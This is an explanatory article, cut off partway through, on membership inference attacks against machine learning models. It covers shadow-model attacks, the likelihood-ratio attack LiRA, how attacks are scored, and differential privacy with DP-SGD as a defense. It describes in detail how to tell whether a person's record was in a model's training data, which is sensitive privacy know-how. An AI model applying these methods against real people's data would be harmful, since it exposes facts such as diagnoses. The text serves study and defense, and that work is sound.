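# Defending trained machine learning models against membership inference attacks

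## Membership inference and how its success is measured

In a membership inference attack, someone who has a record and can query a machine learning model tries to find out whether that record was in the model's training data. For example, if a clinic trains a model to help doctors choose the right dose of a medicine, using only records of patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was used also learns that the person has the disease. This example comes from *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), the paper that brought the attack to machine learning. In December 2018, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, published a draft announcement of SAILS, a program to develop defenses against this and related attacks (Military Aerospace, *IARPA seeks to apply trusted computing to artificial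 intelligence and machine learning*, 2018).

Researchers call a record that was in the training data a member, any other record a non-member, and the model under attack the target model.

Membership inference measures how much more a model reveals about members, the people whose data it was trained on, than about anyone else. This is a narrower kind of leak than the word "privacy" suggests. A model that has learned a strong link between people's visible traits and their genetic disposition to a disease lets its users draw conclusions about everybody with those traits, including people whose data the developer never had. Shokri and colleagues point out that no developer can prevent this, since a useful model has to find patterns that also hold for people outside its training data. A developer can hope to control the additional information the model reveals about members.

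### Why training leaves a trace

The models in most of these studies are classifiers. A classifier takes a record (an image, a list of purchases, a patient's chart) and assigns it one label from a fixed list. It normally outputs a probability for every label. These probabilities add up to one and are called confidence scores.

Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its outputs. The usual procedure works through the training records in small batches. For each record it computes a loss, typically the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.99 gives 0.01. It then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the batch. Each step tends to raise the correct label's probability for the records in that batch, and these probabilities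 climb over many passes through the data. Training never adjusts the parameters to fit non-members, so their probabilities rise only as far as the patterns in the training data also hold for them.

In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) define overfitting as a model's expected loss on new records from the same source as its training data, minus its expected loss on the training records. Shokri and colleagues used Google's commercial training service to build a model that sorted shoppers into 100 buying styles. It labeled 99.9% of its training records correctly, but only about 66% of new ones. When their attack identified a record as training data, it was right 93.5% of the time. With only two buying styles, accuracy on new records rose to 98.4%, and the attack was right 50.5% of the time when it identified a record as training data, about the same as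 random guessing.

Overfitting does not explain all of the leakage. One model that Shokri and colleagues trained with Amazon's service had a wider gap than the Google model but leaked less. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is enough to make an attack possible, but not necessary. They built a training procedure, which a malicious supplier could give a customer, whose models predict almost as well as honest ones but reveal membership through their outputs. The gap is also an average over all records, so it can be small even when a model strongly memorizes a few unusual ones, meaning that its output on each depends on that record having been in the training data. Memorization is worse when there is little data, and *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) reports that small hospital cohorts often lead to models with high memorization.

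High confidence alone is weak evidence of membership. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021), in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that many modern networks are overconfident and assign high scores to records outside their training data, sometimes even to inputs of a very different kind. An attacker who treats a high score as a sign of membership will then wrongly label many non-members as members.

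### The membership game

Researchers state the attack as a game between an attacker and a challenger, who plays the part of the developer. Yeom and colleagues wrote the version that most later work starts from. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of such definitions, give an equivalent form:

1. The challenger draws n − 1 training records at random from some population, then two more records, a candidate and a substitute.
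2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads the candidate joins the training set; on tails the substitute does.
3. The challenger trains the target model on the resulting n records.
4. The attacker receives the candidate and access to the model, and guesses how the coin fell.

An attacker who ignores the model guesses right half the time, because nothing else the attacker receives depends on the coin. Any accuracy above one half therefore comes from the model.

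This property is easy to break. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) draws non-members only from outside the training set. If a single record accounts for half of all draws from the population, that record is almost certain to be in the training set, so an attacker who receives it as the candidate can call it a member without querying the model. Salem and colleagues use this case to explain why the original game allows a "non-member" to coincide, by chance, with a training record. In a large and varied population, the difference between the two games hardly matters.

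How the challenger picks the candidate matters more because it determines whose risk the game measures. A random candidate gives the average risk, which can hide the high risk to a patient with a rare complication whose record the model has nearly memorized. A game with one fixed candidate measures the risk for that record, and a game in which the attacker picks the candidate measures the worst case. The measured risk also depends on the other training records. Many evaluations average over models trained on different random data sets, whereas *Lost in the Averages* (2024) proposes keeping the developer's real training set and swapping only the target record for a reference record. When a clinic releases one model trained on one set of patients, this comes much closer to measuring those patients' actual risk.

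A person may also contribute several records, such as one for each visit. Salem and colleagues treat this as a separate, user-level game, which is easier because the attacker can test a group of records.

### What the attacker sees and knows

With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as with a model behind a cloud service. In most studies, those outputs include confidence scores. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the predicted label, which is all that some spam filters show. With white-box access, the attacker has the model itself, including its parameters, as when a company ships a model inside a phone app. In intermediate cases, the attacker may know only the model's architecture or the public model from which the developer started.

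A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, but turning the parameters into better guesses takes work. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018) found that simply extending black-box attacks to read the network's internal activations as well as its outputs was ineffective. Attacks designed specifically for white-box access succeeded, even against publicly available image classifiers that generalize well.

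Studies also assume the attacker knows a good deal about the data. In most, the attacker has records from the same population as the training set and uses them to train shadow models, which imitate the target model. The attacker chooses the shadow models' training sets and can therefore observe how these models behave on members and non-members. The attacker also has the full candidate record, usually with its correct label.

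In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue that these assumptions exaggerate the threat. They hold that an inference endangers privacy only if it is unequivocal. If the training data cover only part of a population, an attacker who knows a few facts about a target cannot rule out that the member was someone else with the same facts. If the data cover everyone, membership is not secret. This seems right when the attacker knows little about the target. The argument is weaker when the attacker knows something that few people share, such as a long series of laboratory results. In the clinic's data set, membership alone reveals the diagnosis, because every member has the disease. Jebreel and colleagues themselves list training data from a sensitive setting, such as an addiction treatment program, as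 a case in which membership alone can violate privacy.

### Scoring an attack

Most attacks compute a score for the candidate and call it a member if the score passes a threshold. In the simplest attack, which Yeom and colleagues introduced, the score is just the loss with its sign reversed. For any threshold, two shares describe what happens:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags.
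- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags.

A stricter threshold lowers both the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

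Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers when half of the candidates are members, or (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2. Yeom and colleagues prefer the membership advantage, TPR − FPR, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so either measure can be computed from the other. Precision is the share of candidates labeled as members that really are members. TPR at low FPR is the share of members that an attack finds when its FPR is fixed at a very low value, often 0.1%.

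These measures can rank the same attacks differently. Suppose two attacks are each tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Attack A has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%, so it flags 600 members and 400 non-members. Its accuracy is 60%, and 60% of the records it flags are members. Attack B has a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 0.1%, so it flags 50 members and one non-member. Because it misses 950 members, its accuracy is only about 52%, and its advantage is 0.049, compared with 0.20 for Attack A. Yet 50 of the 51 records it flags are members. Attack B is therefore a much greater threat to a patient who is one of those 50.

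Carlini and colleagues found the same contrast in a real model. They trained an image classifier that was 92% accurate on new images and ran the loss attack on it, which reached a balanced accuracy of 60%. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack most confidently labeled as members, 48% were members. Of the 1% with the highest loss, which it labeled as non-members, all were non-members. The attack could reliably identify non-members but not members, and its TPR was 0% at an FPR of 0.1%. The AUC can mislead in the same way, because it averages over error rates that no practical attacker would accept. In *ImpMIA* (2025), two attacks on one image data set both had an AUC of about 0.81, but one found far more members at very low FPR.

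For these reasons, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting TPR at low FPR together with the whole ROC curve on a logarithmic scale, and much of the later literature has followed them. The choice of metric depends on which mistake is worse. An evaluator who screens a model for copyrighted works may want to miss almost no members. For that purpose, *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes reporting the share of non-members that an attack correctly identifies while missing only, say, 0.1% of members.

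A very low FPR is also hard to measure. Attack B's FPR is based on one false accusation among 1,000 non-members, and there could easily have been none or three by chance. In the laboratory, researchers can measure the rate more precisely by using more non-members and training more models. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that outside the laboratory, an accuser generally cannot retrain a company's model without the disputed record and so cannot tell how often the attack would accuse falsely.

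### When members are rare

The precision of both attacks assumed as many members as non-members among the candidates. Real candidate pools are often lopsided. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, imagine an epidemic in which the members are the patients whom one hospital admitted and the non-members are the rest of the city. They replace the fair coin in the game with a weighted one, and write precision as

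precision = TPR / (TPR + γ × FPR),

where γ is the number of non-members for each member. The rates stay as they were and only the pool changes. For the two invented attacks, with 1,000 members throughout, this gives:

| Non-members in the pool | Share of members | Attack A: correct accusations | Attack B: correct accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 50 of 51 (98%) |
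| 9,000 | 10% | 600 of 4,200 (14%) | 50 of 59 (85%) |
| 99,000 | 1% | 600 of 40,200 (1.5%) | 50 of 149 (34%) |

As members become rarer, Attack A becomes useless almost immediately. Attack B's precision falls more slowly, but when members are 1% of the pool, two in three of its accusations are wrong. For its precision to return above 95%, it could falsely accuse at most two of the 99,000 non-members. Even an attack with a high advantage can have low precision when members are rare. Jayaraman and colleagues calculate that with an FPR of 1% and 100 non-members for each member, the advantage could be as high as 0.98 while only about half of the accusations would be right.

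Published attacks also become less precise when members are rare. Jebreel and colleagues recomputed the precision of well-known attacks for a pool in which 10% of records are members. The precision of one attack by Shokri and colleagues fell from 97% to 78%. Of 61 pairings of an attack with a data set, 16 kept a precision of at least 95%, though some of the others were counted as failures only because the original papers did not report the necessary figures. The 16 include most results of LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, which runs a separate statistical test for each record. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's precision also dropped substantially when the target models generalized well and members were rare.

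How rare members are depends on what the attacker knew beforehand, so no single figure is realistic for every attacker. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) describes an attacker who knows that a person took part in one of two medical studies, each on a different disease, and can query a model from each. For that attacker, the odds start at one to one. This is a good reason to report TPR and FPR, which do not depend on the proportion of members, and to calculate precision separately for each kind of attacker that concerns the developer.

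## Attack experiments, from shadow models to likelihood ratios

Shokri and colleagues treated membership inference as a classification problem. They trained an attack model to predict, from the target model's confidence scores for a record, whether that record was in the target's training data. Shadow models supply the attack model's training examples, for which membership is known.

### Shadow models and attack classifiers

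The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker gathers records that resemble the target model's training data. For each shadow model, the attacker draws a training set from them and a test set of the same size, with no record in both.
2. The attacker trains the shadow models in the same way as the target model. If the target came from a cloud service, the attacker uploads the shadow training sets to the same service and does not need to know which algorithm it runs.
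3. The attacker queries every shadow model with its own training set and test set. Each answer becomes one example, made up of the record's correct label, the confidence scores, and the tag "in" or "out".
4. The attacker sorts the examples by correct label and trains one attack classifier for each label. The split helps because a model's typical scores differ from label to label, for members and non-members alike.
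5. The attacker queries the target model with the candidate record and passes the scores to the attack classifier for that record's label.

Shokri and colleagues ran this attack on models from Google's Prediction API and Amazon's machine learning service, and on neural networks they trained themselves. They used between 10 and 100 shadow models, depending on the data, and kept the shadow models' data separate from the target's training set. The table gives their results against Google's service. The test pools held as many members as non-members, so random guessing would give a precision of 50%.

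| What the model predicts | Labels | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, from census data | 2 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Handwritten digit | 10 | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Shopping style | 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Shopping style | 20 | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| Main procedure in a hospital stay | 100 | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
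| Type of person, from places visited | 30 | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
| Shopping style | 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |

Precision mostly rises with the gap between the two accuracy columns, but the last two rows have nearly the same gap and very different precision. Shokri and colleagues give the number of labels as one reason. A model with more labels has to retain more detail about its training records, and each query returns more numbers to the attacker. With two labels, the scores add up to one, so the second score tells the attacker nothing new.

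The hospital records came from Texas inpatient discharges and include diagnoses such as schizophrenia. The attack's precision averaged 65.7% but varied widely, exceeding 85% for more than 20 of the 100 procedures.

The attack also flagged almost every member, so its false positive rate (FPR) can be calculated from its precision. On the location data, it flagged 98% of members with 67.8% precision, so it must also have flagged about 47% of non-members. On the shopping data with 100 styles, where precision was 93.5%, the same calculation gives an FPR of about 7%. Neither attack could pick out one person from a large pool with much confidence.

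An attacker may have no suitable records for training shadow models, so Shokri and colleagues tried generating them. One method started from a random record, changed a few features at a time, and kept a change only if it raised the target model's confidence in a chosen label. Each record took 156 queries on average. Shadow models trained on these records gave a precision of 89.6% on the 100 shopping styles, but the attack now found only 53% of members. It did badly on styles with few training records, where the target model was rarely confident enough to guide the search. A simpler method drew each feature separately according to how common its values are in the population. Its precision was 79.5%, but it found 99% of members.

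### Attacks that need less

Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *ML-Leaks*, removed the requirements of this attack one at a time. They first used only one shadow model and gave the attack model only the three highest confidence scores, in descending order and without the record's label. A single attack model could then serve every label. Against a classifier for CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, this attack reached 95% precision and 95% TPR. The original method, with 10 shadow models and 100 attack models, reached 95% precision and 94% TPR.

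They then trained the shadow model on a different kind of data. A shadow model trained on newsgroup posts produced an attack on the CIFAR-100 classifier with 94% precision and a 93% TPR. In this attack, the shadow model only has to show how the top three scores look for a record that a model has fitted closely, rather than imitate the target, and that pattern was much the same for photographs and text. For other pairs, such as handwritten digits and shopping styles, the members and non-members of the two data sets formed no common clusters, and the transfer failed.

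Their last attack uses no shadow model and does not need the candidate's correct label. It flags a record as a member if the target model's highest confidence score for it passes a threshold. To choose the threshold, the attacker feeds the model 1,000 random inputs, such as images of random pixels, and treats them as non-members. A threshold that about 10% of these inputs exceed worked for most data sets, but no fixed number, such as 50% confidence, did.

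These results come from models that few developers would release. The CIFAR-100 classifier correctly labeled only about 22% of new images, 78 percentage points below its accuracy on the training images. On the census data, where the difference was two points, the same attack did about as well as guessing.

Yeom and colleagues' loss attack needs as few resources as the attack without a shadow model. It requires the correct label, one query and no additional models. Carlini and colleagues later compared it with Shokri and colleagues' shadow-model attack on better-trained models, using 256 shadow models for the latter. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with 10 categories, the shadow-model attack had almost the same balanced accuracy as the loss attack, and it found only 0.3% of members at an FPR of 0.1%.

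### Why a single threshold fails

The loss attack compares every record's loss with the same threshold, even though some records are harder to classify than others. In an invented example, a decent classifier gives a clear side view of a truck a probability of 0.98 for "truck" if it never trained on the photograph and 0.99 if it did. For a photograph of a truck half buried in snow, the probability is 0.10 if the classifier never trained on it and 0.90 if it did.

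The attacker now sees scores of 0.98 for the first photograph and 0.90 for the second, which give losses of 0.02 and 0.11. The loss attack therefore ranks the first photograph as the more likely member, when the second is more likely. The clear photograph scores 0.98 even as a non-member, while a model could hardly reach 0.90 on the snowy one without training on it. Changing the threshold does not help, because any threshold loose enough to catch the second photograph also flags the first.

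Carlini and colleagues showed that real images differ in this way. They trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and recorded each image's loss when it was in the training set and when it was not. Some images had a low loss even when left out. Of the images with a high loss when left out, some had a low loss when included, while others still had a high one. With a single threshold, an attacker can confidently conclude only that a record with a very high loss is probably a non-member. This explains why the loss attack was good at recognizing non-members and useless for finding members.

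Carlini and colleagues found that setting a separate threshold for each label raised the AUC on the two CIFAR datasets by about two points but did not improve TPR at low FPR. Setting a threshold for each record does work, and *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes the improvement as large. Sablayrolles and colleagues had already tried this in 2019. They trained shadow models with and without each record and set its threshold midway between the two average losses. When Carlini and colleagues reran that attack on CIFAR-10, it scored 56.3% on the older measure, balanced accuracy, which was below the loss attack, but it found 1.7% of members at an FPR of 0.1%.

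### The likelihood-ratio attack

LiRA starts from the same observation and puts it in the form of a statistical test. The attacker has two hypotheses about the target model: its developer trained it on a data set containing the record, or on one without it. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the best possible test for such a choice. For any FPR the tester is willing to accept, the test that catches the most true cases is the one that computes

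Λ = (probability of the evidence if the record was in) / (probability of the evidence if the record was out)

and answers "in" when Λ is above a threshold.

The full evidence would be the whole target model, but nobody can calculate the probability of obtaining exactly that model. Carlini and colleagues therefore used only the model's confidence p in the record's correct label, and trained shadow models to estimate how p is distributed. For each record, half of the shadow models train on a data set that contains it and half on one that does not.

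Carlini and colleagues fitted a Gaussian, or bell curve, to each group of shadow-model confidences. A Gaussian needs only a mean and a variance, and its formula gives values at the far ends of the curve, where the attacker has no observations. Counting how often the shadow models produce a confidence near the observed one would take far more models. With 256 shadow models, counting alone cannot reach an FPR as low as 0.1%, because that would mean estimating a one-in-a-thousand event from fewer than a thousand observations.

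Confidence itself does not follow a bell curve. It cannot go above 1, and for many records it piles up just below that limit. The loss does not follow one either. So the attack first rescales the confidence to

φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)),

the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the correct label. A confidence of 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9, so values that looked crowded together are now evenly spaced, and the scale has no upper end. In experiments the rescaled scores were close to Gaussian. The calculation needs some care when p is so close to 1 that a computer rounds 1 − p to zero. Adding up the probabilities of all the other labels avoids the problem, but the attacker then needs the full list of confidence scores.

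Here is the whole calculation for an invented record. Suppose the shadow models that trained on it have rescaled scores averaging 5, and the shadow models that did not have scores averaging 2. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The target model's confidence in the correct label is 0.99, which gives a score of 4.6. This lies 0.4 below the "in" average and 2.6 above the "out" average. The height of the "in" curve at that point is 0.368 and the height of the "out" curve is 0.0136, so

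Λ = 0.368 / 0.0136 = exp((2.6² − 0.4²) / 2) ≈ 27.

The observed score is about 27 times as likely if the record was in the training set as if it was not. If the attacker started with even odds, the probability of membership is now about 96%. If only one candidate in 100 is a member, the probability is about 21%.

The same score can be almost uninformative for an easier record. If models not trained on the record average 4.5, and everything else stays the same, the likelihood ratio is 0.93, so a confidence of 0.99 is very slight evidence against membership.

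This is the online version of LiRA. Its drawback is that the attacker has to train new models after learning which record to test, although one set of shadow models can serve many records if each record is in a random half of the training sets. The offline version trains only "out" models, before the attacker has any candidate. It then estimates the probability that a non-member would score at least as high as the record does on the target model. In the example, a non-member would reach 4.6 or more about 0.5% of the time. At an FPR of 0.1% for this record, the attacker would need a score of about 5.1 and so would not flag it.

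### What LiRA found

Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most data sets. For the online attack, they trained half of these models on any given record. The offline attack used 128 "out" models in the main comparison. Training one CIFAR model took six minutes, so training 256 in sequence takes about 26 hours. WikiText-103, in the table below, is a text collection on which they trained a small version of the language model GPT-2. They also ran the attack on the hospital and shopping records, although they consider those data too simple to be very informative.

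| Data | Online, FPR 0.1% | Offline, FPR 0.1% | Online, FPR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.6% | 22.3% | 11.2% |
| WikiText-103 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.09% |
| Texas hospital stays | 33.2% | 24.6% | not given |
| Shopping records | 4.1% | 1.4% | not given |

The entries are true positive rates (TPRs). At a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, random guessing would find 0.1% of members. The offline attack loses at most a fifth of the TPR on the images and the text, but two thirds on the shopping records, so it is not always a good substitute even though it takes less computation. The researchers trained only 64 shadow models for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. At low FPR, the ImageNet model was harder to attack than the CIFAR-10 model, although it was much less accurate on new images.

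LiRA's TPR on CIFAR-10 is 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1%, but the share of its accusations that are correct also depends on how common members are in the pool being tested. About 99% would be correct in a pool with equal numbers of members and non-members, and about 46% in a pool with 99 non-members for each member.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much each component of the attack contributed. On CIFAR-10, per-record thresholds gave a TPR of 1.7%. Rescaling the confidence raised it to 1.9%, and fitting Gaussians raised it to 5.6%. The remaining gain came from querying the target model with mirrored and slightly shifted copies of the image, since training had used such copies too. Two queries per image gave most of this benefit, and 18 gave as much as 162. The effect of each component depends on the others. On CIFAR-100, rescaling alone cut the TPR from 7.4% to 2.8%, but adding the Gaussians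 then raised it to 24.1%.

The attack still works when the attacker has imperfect knowledge. Its success did not change when the shadow models' data did not overlap with the target's training set, though it fell when the attacker's images came from a different source. Against one publicly available classifier, using shadow models of the wrong architecture lowered the TPR from 5% to 4%. Among the training choices, the best predictor of success was whether the attacker correctly guessed which altered copies of the images the developer had trained on. With fewer than 64 shadow models, variance estimates for individual records become unreliable, but an attacker can estimate one variance for all records and get nearly the same result with as few as 16 models.

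In the experiments, CIFAR-10 models with a wider gap between training and test accuracy tended to leak more, but some pairs with identical gaps differed by a factor of 100 in TPR. More accurate models were also more vulnerable overall. The researchers also added 1,000 unusual images to a training set of 50,000. Images from a slightly different source were easier to detect than ordinary ones, and images with deliberately wrong labels were the easiest, because a model can learn a wrong label only by training on that image. In the clinic's data, a patient with a misrecorded or very rare diagnosis would probably also be easy to detect.

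A result such as 8.4% shows that the model leaks at least this much to an attacker with these resources, but a better attack may exist. Only a mathematical guarantee about the training procedure can set an upper limit on the leakage. The CIFAR-10 model looked safe at low FPR when researchers tested it with the loss attack, and LiRA then revealed leakage in the same model. The Neyman–Pearson lemma does not make LiRA the best possible attack, because the lemma applies to all of the evidence, whereas LiRA keeps one number per query and assumes that it follows a bell curve. An attacker who uses more of the model's output, or describes the scores more accurately, might find more members.

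### Successors that cost less

Jebreel and colleagues see the computation that attacks require as a reason to doubt the threat. They classify any attack that trains two or more additional models as computationally demanding, and call an attack disproportionate if it takes as much computation as training the target. By that standard, LiRA requires far more computation than an ordinary attacker would use. The objection matters less for a developer measuring a model's leakage before release, who already has the data and training code and can test every record with one set of shadow models.

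Later attacks tried to keep the per-record threshold while training fewer models. The quantile-regression attack of Bertran and colleagues (2023) trains no shadow models. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* describes an attacker who collects reference records that were not in the target model's training set and queries the target model with them. The attacker then trains a regression model to predict, from a record's content, the range of scores the target model would give it as a non-member. If the attacker accepts an FPR of 1%, the threshold for a candidate is the score that only 1% of non-members like it should exceed. LiRA estimates a record's non-member scores by training models without that record, whereas this attack infers them from similar records. The inference is likely to be weakest for records that resemble no others, which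 are often the most exposed to membership inference.

RMIA (Zarifzadeh et al., 2024) also uses shadow models. Per-record attacks such as LiRA compare how well the target model fits the candidate record with how well models that never trained on that record fit it. RMIA makes this comparison for other records from the population too, compares the candidate's result with each of theirs, and then adapts the threshold to the candidate. RMIA and LiRA both depend on the scores that a model releases, while other attacks target models that release only labels.

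Repeated queries also take little compute, but they help only if the attacker chooses them well. Jayaraman and colleagues proposed adding random noise to a record and watching how the loss changes. They reasoned that training leaves a member near a local minimum, where most changes raise the loss. Carlini and colleagues tried this with 100 noisy copies per record and found no improvement at low FPR, whereas querying the mirrored and shifted copies that the target model had trained on did help.

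### Choosing an attack and trusting the result

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* says LiRA is widely regarded as the strongest black-box attack at very low FPR. It adds that white-box attacks gain little over black-box ones, because the loss on a record is the best single predictor of membership. Carlini and colleagues had similarly found that adding information from the model's gradients, which show how its parameters would shift to fit a record better, raised the AUC but not the TPR at low FPR.

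*A Full-Pipeline Framework* argues that published comparisons between attacks are often unfair. The studies behind LiRA, RMIA and the quantile-regression attack tune the attack's settings with the true membership labels, which the paper calls audit mode. Older attacks, such as that of Shokri and colleagues, have to be tuned on the attacker's own data, which it calls attack mode. The benchmark adapts each method to both modes and finds that an attack's effectiveness depends heavily on the mode and the metric, so no single attack is best. A developer looking for the worst case should tune with the true labels and report TPR at low FPR, while someone estimating what an outsider could do should tune without them. The difference between the two results shows how much of an attack's strength comes from tuning that a real attacker could not do.

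Evaluations can also overstate leakage. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) examines the usual practice of training every shadow model on a random half of one fixed data set. Two such halves share many records, so the models resemble one another more than models trained on fresh data would. A record's scores then vary too little, which makes "in" and "out" look further apart than they are. Training on halves reduces the variance due to the choice of data by about 50%. If a record's "in" and "out" averages are really one standard deviation apart, and all the variation comes from the data, this alone raises the AUC for that record from 0.76 to 0.84.

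The simplest correction divides the variance by the same factor. This can correct too much, because some of the variation comes from the randomness of training, which does not shrink. Jälkö and colleagues therefore also propose training shadow models on two different fractions of the data and using the difference to separate the two sources of variation. Without such a correction, the lower bound that an attack establishes may be a little too high.

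A second problem arises when evaluators pool the scores of many records to measure a very low FPR and apply one threshold to all the likelihood ratios, because the same threshold gives different records different FPRs. In the invented case above, with averages three standard deviations apart, a non-member's ratio reaches 27 about 0.5% of the time. For a record whose averages are only one standard deviation apart, the rate is about 0.007%. The pooled FPR averages these unequal rates, and Jälkö and colleagues warn that this can change which training method or defense appears more private. Offline LiRA avoids the problem because its score for each record is already tied to that record's own FPR.

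An average TPR can obscure even larger differences between records. Jälkö and colleagues cite an experiment by Aerni and colleagues (2024) in which the average TPR was 4% at an FPR of 0.1%, but the attack could identify the most exposed records 99.9% of the time.

Jebreel and colleagues point to an evaluation under realistic conditions in which the records LiRA flagged as vulnerable differed considerably between runs. *A Full-Pipeline Framework* cites work showing that attacks with similar overall success often find entirely different members.

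Some of this variation would remain even with a perfect attack. In the invented case, a member's score passes the 5.1 needed for an FPR of 0.1% about 46% of the time. If a developer trained two models on the same records with different randomness, the attack would flag that member in exactly one of them about half the time. A list of vulnerable records from a single run is therefore unreliable, and a patient may be missing from it by chance. Repeating the attack over many target models gives a steadier estimate for each record, but each repetition requires more training.

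Developers who lack the resources for this can use a simpler warning sign. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found that the ratio of a model's average loss on new records to its average loss on training records closely tracked LiRA's success. Computing the ratio requires no attack or shadow models, but because it uses averages over all records, developers cannot use it to identify which patients are exposed.

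## What differential privacy proves, and how DP-SGD supplies it

Differential privacy (DP) is the standard way to prove an upper limit on what a model leaks. The limit holds for every possible attack, including those nobody has invented yet.

### The definition

DP is a property of randomized procedures. Suppose a clinic publishes the average cholesterol level of its patients. Anyone who knows every patient's level but one can work out the missing level. The clinic can prevent this by adding random noise that is large compared with the difference one patient makes to the average. The published number is then almost equally likely whether or not that patient is in the data. This example comes from *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019). The same idea applies to training, where the clinic publishes a model instead of a number.

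Let D and D′ be two data sets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. A randomized procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits the factor by which adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result, and delta (δ) is a small extra probability allowed on top of that limit. The probabilities come only from the procedure's randomness. The limit has to hold for every pair of data sets that differ by one record, however unusual that record is.

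Most procedures need δ because they add Gaussian noise, which is drawn from a bell curve. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) explains that Gaussian noise never satisfies the definition with δ = 0, whatever the value of ε. If one record shifts the bell curve slightly, the ratio between the old and new curves grows without limit toward the far ends, so no single factor covers every result. Delta allows for the rare results that the factor does not cover. Laplace noise has heavier tails and needs no δ.

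Delta has to be very small. Publishing the complete record of one randomly chosen patient out of n, and nothing else, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ of about 1/n, even though that patient would lose all privacy. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) therefore prefer a δ below 1/n in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*.

### The limit on every attack

The limit on membership inference follows from the definition in one step. Any attack on a particular record divides all possible models into those for which it answers "member" and those for which it does not. Let S be the set of models that lead to the answer "member", let D contain the record and let D′ lack it. Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the attack's TPR, and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is its FPR. The definition becomes

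TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

The argument does not depend on how the attacker chose S. It applies to LiRA with any number of shadow models, as well as to an attacker who knows every other record in the data. It also applies to an attacker with only black-box or label-only access, because the model's outputs are computed from its parameters, and this computation cannot add information about the training data.

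Applying the same inequality to the records the attack does not flag gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ, which matters when ε is large. When δ is zero and a record is equally likely to be a member or a non-member, the attack's precision is at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), as Kulynych and Honkela (2026) note in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*. The table gives these limits for δ small enough to ignore.

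| ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest precision, even odds | Highest precision, 99 non-members per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 1 the guarantee is strong. LiRA found 8.4% of members in an ordinary CIFAR-10 model at an FPR of 0.1%, whereas no attack could find more than 0.27% at that FPR if the model had been trained with ε = 1. If a record is equally likely to be a member or a non-member, an attacker's claim that it is a member is right at most 73% of the time. At ε = 8 the formulas rule out very little. The factor e^8 is about 2,981, so an attack could find nearly every member while wrongly flagging only one non-member in 1,000. The limit only begins to matter at much lower FPRs, such as 0.001%, where the highest possible TPR is 3%.

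### Clipping and noise during training

Abadi and colleagues limited each record's influence at every step of training, in a method called differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). They rejected the alternative of training a model in the usual way and adding noise to the finished parameters, because nobody has a useful, tight estimate of how far one record can move those parameters. The noise would have to cover the worst case, which would make the model useless.

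Ordinary training already works with gradients. The gradient for a record is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that describes how the loss on that record changes as each parameter changes. Its norm is its length, the square root of the sum of the squares. DP-SGD repeats these steps:

1. Sample a batch. Each record joins independently with probability q, so the batch size varies around an average L.
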